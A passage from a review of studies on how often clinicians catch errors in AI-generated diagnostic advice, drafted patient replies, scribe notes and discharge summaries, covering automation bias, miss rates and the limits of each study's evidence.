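|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

The harm from wrong advice was therefore about 18 percentage points. Comparing only the final results, as the design of the Pakistani trial requires, would give a gap of 56 points. Much of that gap arises because CORA's right answers helped physicians and because CORA tended to be wrong on questions that physicians also found hard.

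Physicians received wrong advice in 92 decisions. They had started with the right answer in 48 of these, and they kept it in 31 of the 48 (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17. In the other 44 decisions, they had started with a wrong answer and never changed to the right one.

Physicians might have changed some answers on a second look even without advice, but probably not many. When CORA's advice matched a correct first answer, physicians abandoned that answer in only six of 473 decisions. This may understate how often they change their minds without advice, because the matching advice would have discouraged second thoughts. Even so, the rate is far below the 17 of 48 who switched when CORA was wrong.

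Citations seemed to make a large difference. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded even if it doesn't establish the answer.

The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. The researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to read a passage as supporting it, so being persuaded could have caused the favorable rating rather than resulted from it.

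In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients each, first alone, then with a list of ten suggestions from an OpenAI model, and finally with the model's reasoning. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians' performance often stayed the same or got worse. Only the declines count as harm, since there is no reason to expect a wrong list to help.

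### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In these experiments, physicians read a finished case, but in an actual consultation they gather the information themselves, and an AI's suggestions can influence what they ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that works during the conversation. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among the authors' affiliations.

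Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service each spoke with 20 simulated patients, voiced by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, the physician saw a constantly updated list of possible diagnoses, with short reasons and suggestions for questions and examinations. In the other 120, the physician worked without AI. Physicians couldn't use other reference sources in either condition, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in practice.

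Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis on the physician's list was correct in 56.4% of consultations with the assistant and 50.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where the physician couldn't see it. Among consultations in which its main suggestion was wrong, they counted how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the error. This happened in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the assistant was visible and 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden.

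Physicians often made the same mistake as the assistant even when its suggestion was hidden, so the assistant can't be blamed for all 29 errors. The simulated patient's symptoms may have pointed to the wrong disease. The adjusted increase in these errors from seeing the wrong suggestion was 17.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the assistant may have had no effect on them or may have nearly doubled them.

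In the same counts, physicians' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 82% of consultations when they could see it and in 64% when they couldn't. This increase of about 18 points is close to the increase for wrong suggestions, so physicians seem to have moved towards the assistant's answer about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. With so few consultations, though, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Sivaraman and colleagues found a similar pattern in sepsis treatment.

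The comparison is also weakened because the assistant's suggestions depended on the conversation, and visible suggestions could change that conversation. For example, a physician who saw a wrong suggestion might ask only about symptoms that fit it, making the assistant more likely to repeat it. The consultations with wrong suggestions may therefore have differed between the two conditions in ways that random assignment can't correct. Planting errors would avoid this problem but make the suggestions less realistic.

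### Choosing when to ask

Physicians can choose when to consult a language model, so they could form their own opinion first. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, general practice trainees in Germany typically described doing this. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews can't show how often doctors succeed in doing what they intend.

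Some evidence suggests that people defer more to an AI recommendation when they see it before making their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research that found this in both physicians and laypeople. The effect was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first.

However, seeing the model's answer first can help if the model is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The model alone scored well on these cases, so the trial mainly measured the benefit of following good advice.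 Among clinicians who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 8%.

Everett and colleagues also found that a model's second opinion may not be independent. When clinicians answered first and gave the model their own diagnoses along with the case, the list it was supposed to produce independently included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. Some of this difference may have arisen because clinicians who had already seen the model's list deliberately added other possibilities. But if the model was repeating what the clinicians had told it, its agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

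## Do physicians catch harmful errors in drafted replies to patients?

A drafted reply to a patient usually appears in the doctor's usual inbox without being requested, unlike a diagnostic opinion that the doctor asks a language model to give. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. A clinician with a full inbox may be glad to approve any draft that looks reasonable.

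### How a draft reaches the patient

Most of the live systems that researchers have studied run inside Epic, a widely used electronic health record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the process works at a Dutch university hospital. When a patient's message arrives, a language model sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. The software combines that category's instructions with the message and parts of the patient's record, such as allergies and current medicines, and GPT-4 then drafts a reply. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

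The Dutch software required clinicians to open a draft before sending it, but couldn't ensure that they read it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a 103-word draft that a physician replaced with a 59-word reply. The draft already ended with a notice that a named employee had reviewed and edited it, so the patient would have received that notice even if the physician had sent the draft unchanged.

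### Twenty physicians and four erroneous drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors.

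Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. In a third, the AI failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

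Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 35% and 45% sent a given erroneous draft unedited. The others who missed the error edited the draft but left the error in.

| What physicians did with each erroneous draft | Physicians (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Sent it untouched | 7 to 9 |
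| Edited it but left the error | 4 to 8 |
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |

A physician who sent a draft unchanged may have skimmed it, or may have read it carefully and agreed with it. Physicians who edited the draft had worked on the text and still left the error in, so requiring clinicians to change something before sending would not solve the problem.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the four errors, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected them all. Fifteen missed the most dangerous error, which involved a child's ketoacidosis. The overall average implies that about 13 physicians, on average, missed each of the other three. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelling and assumed that the patient would understand, but probably none would knowingly leave a child's ketoacidosis untreated.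 The draft's advice about stomach viruses probably read well, and physicians could only tell it was wrong by working out the problem from the patient's message.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 physicians. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%. Four errors are also too few to represent the mistakes that language models make.

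Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the share of erroneous drafts, which was 22% for every physician. If they are right, physicians would miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic where errors are rarer.

### What the physicians thought of the drafts

After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. Since all but one of the 20 had sent at least one erroneous reply, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one.

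Physicians might reasonably rate the tool as helpful, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no error. But a physician who misses an error has no reason to lower the rating because of it, so a hospital that relies on satisfaction surveys to monitor its drafting software would learn little about the errors that reach patients.

### Drafts for cancer patients in 2024

In *The effect of using a large language model* (*Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions themselves and later edited drafts written by GPT-4. They didn't know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts.

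The oncologists judged 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% good enough to send without changes. Mass General Brigham reported that, if nobody had edited the drafts, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% could have led to death. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the 7% as a risk of severe harm or death, which would explain why it is much smaller than the 17.9% of drafts that the oncologists didn't judge safe. The dangerous drafts most often left out advice to seek care immediately, the same kind of omission as in Biro's blood clot draft.

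The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written on their own. The same doctors produced both sets, so the drafts probably caused the shift. Much of what the doctors kept was educational material, which may have helped patients. The similarity doesn't measure how often the doctors missed errors, because a doctor can keep most of a draft's wording and still add the one sentence that sends the patient to hospital.

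### What doctors write without a draft

Biro and colleagues' experiment can't show how many errors the drafts caused, because it had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some physicians would presumably miss the ketoacidosis in the message about the sick child even without a draft. Researchers could test this by giving the message to other physicians without a draft and counting how many recognise the condition.

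In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

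Answers that doctors wrote from scratch received 14 harmful ratings, compared with seven for edited drafts and five for drafts that the model revised on instruction. Doctors' own replies therefore can't be assumed to be a safe baseline. They also averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for edited drafts, which leaves less room for warnings. One answer that raters considered inaccurate and harmful said only that the patient should avoid complete bed rest and could resume their daily activities.

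These results don't show that the doctors checked the drafts well. The researchers planted no errors, and most of GPT-4o's drafts were accurate. The doctors who could edit the text directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%). The average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, which is enough to read the question and a short paragraph but leaves little time for checking.

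The physicians did correct some errors. GPT-4o wrongly assured patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation. One doctor rewrote that sentence, and another told the model to delete it.

Doctors also noticed things they chose not to change. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing hair, although he would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". In a simulation like Biro's, advice that a doctor disagreed with but left in would look the same as an error the doctor never noticed.

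### Errors in drafts for real patients

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), Stanford researchers had a physician review 100 drafts that the hospital's system wrote in everyday use between October 2024 and January 2025. The physician found at least one error in 57 of them.

The true share is probably lower, because the researchers took half of the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, and it flagged only about a fifth of all drafts. Not every error was dangerous, since the physician also counted drafts that didn't follow the clinic's usual procedures.

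Stanford's records also contained the replies that clinicians sent. Researchers could compare those replies with the 57 erroneous drafts to measure how often clinicians missed errors in real messages, but the reviewing physician judged only the drafts.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Hu and colleagues found that in the American live pilots that reported usage, clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

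*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system for almost a year. The staff used 19.4% of drafts. This is presumably a share of the messages they answered, because the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* lists the researchers' possible reasons for the low use, including a poor fit with how clinicians work and the effort of reading a constant stream of often irrelevant drafts.

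The Dutch hospital seems to be an exception, since clinicians there started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. But in more than half of those cases they discarded nearly all of its text, and they kept a meaningful part of it in only 227 replies, about 25% of all replies. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%. All departments used the same instructions, and the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, so the drafts may have been of little use for complicated questions.

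When the Dutch clinicians kept a meaningful part of a draft, 86% of the words in a typical reply matched the draft. An error in one of these drafts would have had a good chance of remaining in the reply unless the clinician was looking for it.

### What reading and editing cost

Checking a draft takes time, which reduces the benefit of having one. Dutch clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds when they wrote from scratch, but they took 53 seconds to begin instead of 34. The total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it.

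Drafts can take up time even when staff don't use them. The New York researchers estimated that reading a draft increased the time spent on a message by about 135%, TechTarget reports, although they couldn't be sure which unused drafts staff had read. In the same study, staff still answered messages 6.76% sooner with AI drafts.

*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a more recent study with a similar contradiction. Having the software was associated with slower turnaround, but using it was associated with faster replies. Clinicians did no less work after hours. Replies may have been faster with the software because clinicians choose drafts for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

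Poursoltan and colleagues examined which edits take physicians the most time. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that messages interpreting clinical information took the longest to edit individually, but edits about scheduling took more time in total because they were so common. Much of the editing may therefore have little to do with medical errors.

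### How much would clinicians change?

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would have needed. It compared the drafts with real replies that clinicians wrote between 2020 and 2024, drawn from 146,000 conversations with patients at Dartmouth Health, a rural hospital system. According to the paper, the hospital wasn't using the models for live messages, although Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

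They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their test messages from the rest. For each test message, another language model compared the AI's draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It estimated two things:

precision = share of the draft that the clinician would keep

recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains

The researchers combined precision and recall into a single score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 1 for a draft that needs no editing and 0 for one with nothing worth keeping. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. Its precision was only 0.20, so a clinician would have deleted about four fifths of what it wrote. These scores come from 100 partly synthetic messages, far fewer than the headline number of conversations.

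The researchers also treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, and it scored 0.24, about the same as Gemini's. Clinicians would apparently rewrite a competent colleague's reply about as much, so heavy editing is weak evidence that a draft contains errors.

But some of the differences were medically important. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special guidance did so in only 2%. A 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician checking the AI's draft might find nothing false in it and still fail to ask the most important question.

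The Dartmouth team hasn't yet measured how long clinicians would take to edit these drafts. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts won't help much until physicians need to change less than 30% of the content.

### Why low use doesn't show that clinicians catch errors

Low use protects patients from errors in the drafts, but it reveals nothing about how well clinicians check the drafts they do use. The number of harmful replies depends on both:

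harmful replies sent = drafts × share with a harmful error × share used × miss rate in used drafts

Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, 7% contain a harmful error, and clinicians use 20% of drafts whether or not they contain one. They would use 14 harmful drafts. If they missed two thirds of the errors, as in Biro's simulation, about nine harmful replies would reach patients. The hospital would report the same 20% use if clinicians caught every error and no harmful replies reached patients.

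In practice, clinicians probably discard some drafts because they notice a mistake, which would reduce the number of harmful replies. But they will tend to discard drafts with obvious mistakes and keep those with plausible ones, such as the advice about stomach viruses. The miss rate in the drafts they use could therefore be higher than the miss rate across all drafts.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest their results imply safe use, but they measured time and the words shared by the drafts and final replies, not whether either contained errors.

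Clinicians may also use drafts more as the models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from two newer systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians expected the newer drafts to need less editing, but the study didn't establish that the newer drafts were safe. If better drafts raised use from 20% to 60% in the invented example, about 28 harmful replies would reach patients instead of nine, unless the new model also made fewer harmful errors or clinicians caught more of them.

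## Do clinicians catch errors in drafted notes and discharge papers?

A doctor checking a drafted reply can see the patient's message on the same screen. Notes and discharge papers are harder to check because they condense something much longer, either a conversation that has just ended or a hospital record. Colleagues who weren't there will later rely on these documents and are even less likely to notice a mistake.

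### How the software drafts a note

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial AI scribes at the University of California, Irvine, that draft separate sections for the patient's history, examination, test results and plan. Clinicians choose which sections to insert into the record. Checking a draft against the recording, rather than from memory, could use up the time the scribe saved.

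Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to draft a discharge summary from what staff have already written in the patient's electronic record. A clinician reviews and edits the draft before signing it off.

Some developers limit what the model can read. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues built a tool for a large hospital in Seoul. It uses only the emergency department's first record and either the list of orders or the request for a specialist's opinion. The model has less material to get wrong, but the draft will omit anything that staff recorded elsewhere.

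Invented facts can take as long to check as omissions. If a draft wrongly says that a patient was given a splint, a doctor who wasn't in the room can confirm the error only by looking through the record and finding no mention of one.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

The most direct evidence on how well doctors check these drafts comes from a randomised trial from October 2026, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge papers that doctors either assembled from standard templates or edited from a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis included 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

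The researchers compared the drafts with the final papers and counted how many errors of two kinds the doctors had corrected.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number of errors | Corrected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that nothing in the record supported | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Abbreviation written out wrongly | 22 | 6 | 73% |

Doctors often use abbreviations with more than one meaning, and a model that spells them out may use the wrong term. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

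The miss rates are imprecise because there were only 22 errors of each kind. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 39% for unsupported statements and 52% to 87% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two rates is probably real, although several errors may have come from the same draft or the same doctor, so they may not be independent.

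Yesil suggests that doctors easily spot claims with no basis in the chart but skim past a plausible but wrong expansion of an abbreviation. Doctors who wrote the abbreviation themselves may also see the meaning they intended, as people do when they proofread their own work. Some may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because they thought it was harmless.

In total, doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45%. Doctors checking draft replies missed about two thirds, but the errors were too different for this to show that doctors check discharge papers more carefully.

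None of the 117 final medical records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of the records were AI-drafted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. We also can't credit the doctors' checking for the lack of serious errors without knowing how many the drafts contained before editing.

The AI drafts made no clear difference to how well families understood the discharge information, which was the trial's main outcome.

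### Why counting edits doesn't count catches

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but almost half of the known errors were still in the final papers. A hospital that tracked only the share of drafts edited might overestimate how carefully its doctors were checking.

Most of the editing may have had little to do with these errors. The doctors edited 48 drafts but corrected these errors only 24 times, so in at least half of the edited drafts they corrected neither kind.

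The content of clinicians' edits is more informative than their frequency, but it has the same problem. Guo and colleagues compared the scribes' drafts with the final notes for 200 visits with 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and recorded the subject or subjects of each.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
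| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians clearly changed more than the wording, but an edit to clinical content, such as a medicine or a diagnosis, doesn't always correct an error. In one of the researchers' examples, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. In another, the clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which made a true statement more precise.

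The comparison also leaves out the errors that clinicians missed, because Guo and colleagues didn't check the notes against the conversations. They selected only notes that clinicians had edited, which excludes any note a clinician signed without reading.

Figures on how much of a draft clinicians keep are just as hard to interpret. Nadalini (2026) reports a nine-week pilot at a Dutch hospital in which 25 residents and physician assistants generated 379 draft discharge summaries. They copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify AI text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Staff may have rewritten much of what they copied, perhaps because it was wrong or because they preferred their own wording. Physicians used drafts at a similar rate in a study described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), including AI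 text in 57% of 384 final notes.

The errors that physicians report don't show how many they miss, but researchers sometimes treat these reports as evidence that physicians catch errors. TechTarget quotes researchers who say that omissions in AI-drafted discharge summaries "were identifiable during physician review". If the researchers learned of the omissions from the reviewing physicians, they would not have heard about any that the physicians overlooked.

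### How many errors do scribes make?

If errors are common, even careful clinicians will sign some of them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. These included British recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes.

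The researchers used language models to find the errors. One searched every note twelve times, usually for a particular kind of mistake, and proposed 13,678 possible errors, rating 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of those 5,898 with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements.

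Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one of the remaining 618 errors. That total includes repeats because different searches sometimes found the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that about 265 errors were distinct. The share of notes with an error ranged from 21% to 42% across the three products. The researchers caution against ranking them because the products didn't all receive the consultations in the same form.

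Errors about allergies and medicines were the most common. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry might lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin if the patient had a heart attack.

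Two of the products also invented physical examinations. During one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still described the patient's rash under the physical examination heading. Other notes recorded planned tests as already done.

Some of these errors should be easier to catch than others. A doctor who has just finished a phone consultation knows there was no examination, but may not remember the exact dose of paracetamol after seeing several more patients. Fox and colleagues didn't test this, because no clinician reviewed the notes for signing. Their 31.3% is therefore the share of drafts, not signed notes, that contained an error.

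The scribes also worked without a patient record, which many hospitals would provide. Some errors, such as an invented name or sex, would be less likely with one. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

### Why the error rate depends on who is counting

The definition of an error creates a larger uncertainty. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again with more lenient instructions for accepting a possible error, the share of proposed errors that the models accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained at least one error.

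Two clinicians checked samples of the results and judged 32 of the 33 accepted errors to be real, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. The strict standard may therefore miss many real errors. Alternatively, as the researchers acknowledge, clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a checker has flagged, which would be a form of automation bias.

The number of omissions found depends especially on the review method. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. A reviewer who expects a note to mention everything the patient said will find many more omissions than one who looks only for missing facts that could affect treatment.

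Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so their error rate is an important baseline, as it is for diagnosis. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by Palm and colleagues, who were writing for a scribe company. Reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. If both figures are right, AI added 11 percentage points to the physicians' rate.

They also cite a study by Bergman and colleagues, researchers at another company, in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it flagged errors in 6.2%. Clinicians may have overlooked many errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. Either way, a study that relies on clinicians to find errors could report a rate several times lower than one that uses software.

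A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with ordinary note-writing. Fox and colleagues report that the scribe groups covered 48,349 visits. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, writes that both scribes improved some measures of burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The researchers learned of these inaccuracies by surveying physicians and didn't audit the notes. The trial therefore shows that physicians noticed some important errors in everyday use, but not what share of such errors they noticed.

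Drafts based on written records also contain many errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on summaries that two older OpenAI models wrote of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, while 42% contained invented information and 47% omitted relevant facts. Most errors were minor, averaging 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, but three scored high enough to suggest a risk of permanent harm or worse.

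Invented information was most common in the care plan section, and omissions were most common in the history and examination. A clinician with little time could use this pattern to decide where to look for each kind of error, though newer models may make these errors in different sections.

### What clinicians say about their own checking

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital early in 2026 about how carefully they check AI output. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of those 56 used ChatGPT, typically to write referral letters and discharge summaries, so the survey provides little evidence about AI scribes.

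On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding.

Neither figure measures how often errors were missed. The 70.3% is people's own estimate of a habit they know they should have, so it may be too high. People can also read every line without checking it against the record. The doctors in the paediatric trial could have read each wrongly expanded abbreviation and found it plausible.

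The 64.3% is the share of people who had ever noticed an error, so it depends on how much they used the software and how well they checked. Someone who never checks would report no errors.

Even if the estimates are accurate, about 30% of errors would enter the record without a line-by-line check, assuming errors are equally common in the outputs that clinicians check and those they don't. Clinicians would also miss some of the errors in the outputs they do check.

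Users who trusted AI more tended to check a smaller share of its output, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less could also lead them to trust the software more, because they find fewer errors. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations, and both may be true. General worry about mistakes doesn't seem to guarantee checking, since 73.2% of the regular users said they were concerned about factual errors.

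Fewer than half of the 315 people invited returned the questionnaire, so the sample may not be typical even of this hospital. People who are interested in AI, or confident about how they use it, may have been more likely to answer.

### When editing makes a draft worse

Song and colleagues tested hospitals' usual assumption that a doctor's review can only improve a draft. Six emergency physicians first wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other emergency physicians then scored the handwritten notes, the untouched drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

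| Average score | Handwritten note | Untouched draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but less complete and slightly less correct. Doctors who shorten a note will sometimes cut a detail that a reader wanted, which would explain the loss of completeness. The drop in correctness is more worrying, though it's unclear from the scores whether the physicians introduced mistakes or removed accurate information. Edited drafts still scored higher than handwritten notes on all four measures, and took a median of 32 seconds instead of 69.5.

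The evidence that editing did harm is weak. The differences were small, at 0.11 points for completeness and 0.07 for correctness, and the raters agreed with each other less about correctness than about anything else. They also saw each untouched draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When the researchers used only each rater's first scores for each case, the edited drafts were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer statistically significant. That analysis used only a sixth of the scores, however, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

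Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for specific errors and found one fabricated treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. One fabrication is too little evidence to estimate a miss rate, and the task was easier than usual because the physicians had already written up the same patient by hand that day.

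The drafts also left out relevant information in six cases. Physicians had left the same items out of 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%), so the researchers concluded that these details probably weren't critical to safety. But in the other 15 notes, the physician had included the item. The researchers didn't check whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft, which would have been a good test of how well people notice omissions.

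A small randomised trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. Seventeen physicians in an eye department wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients, eight by editing AI drafts and nine without AI. Specialists rated the overall quality of each document from 0 to 10.

| Average score | Written without AI | Untouched draft | Edited draft |
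|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for letters. Only one specialist rated each case, so one person's preferences could have a large effect. The specialists also correctly guessed when a document was an edited draft more than half the time, which suggests they weren't fully blind to how the physicians had produced it.

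Differences in draft quality may explain why the two studies disagree. The Seoul researchers had trained their model on 592 of the hospital's own cases, and its drafts scored higher than the physicians' handwritten notes on everything except conciseness. The Kyoto tool used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, and its drafts scored lower than what physicians wrote alone. Physicians therefore had more to fix in the Kyoto drafts, while their edits to the Seoul drafts were more likely to make them worse. If this explanation is right, editing will add less as drafting software improves, but someone will still need to catch occasional false entries, such as a splint that nobody applied.

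## What helps clinicians catch more errors?

Hospitals can try to help clinicians catch more AI errors, or try to reduce the number of errors that reach them. Researchers have tested warning clinicians about the AI's reliability and having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer. They have also tested automated error checks on AI systems, but without clinicians. Training clinicians on known AI failures is still mostly a proposal, and support for changing AI thresholds comes largely from calculations using past scans.

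### A traffic light for the model's advice

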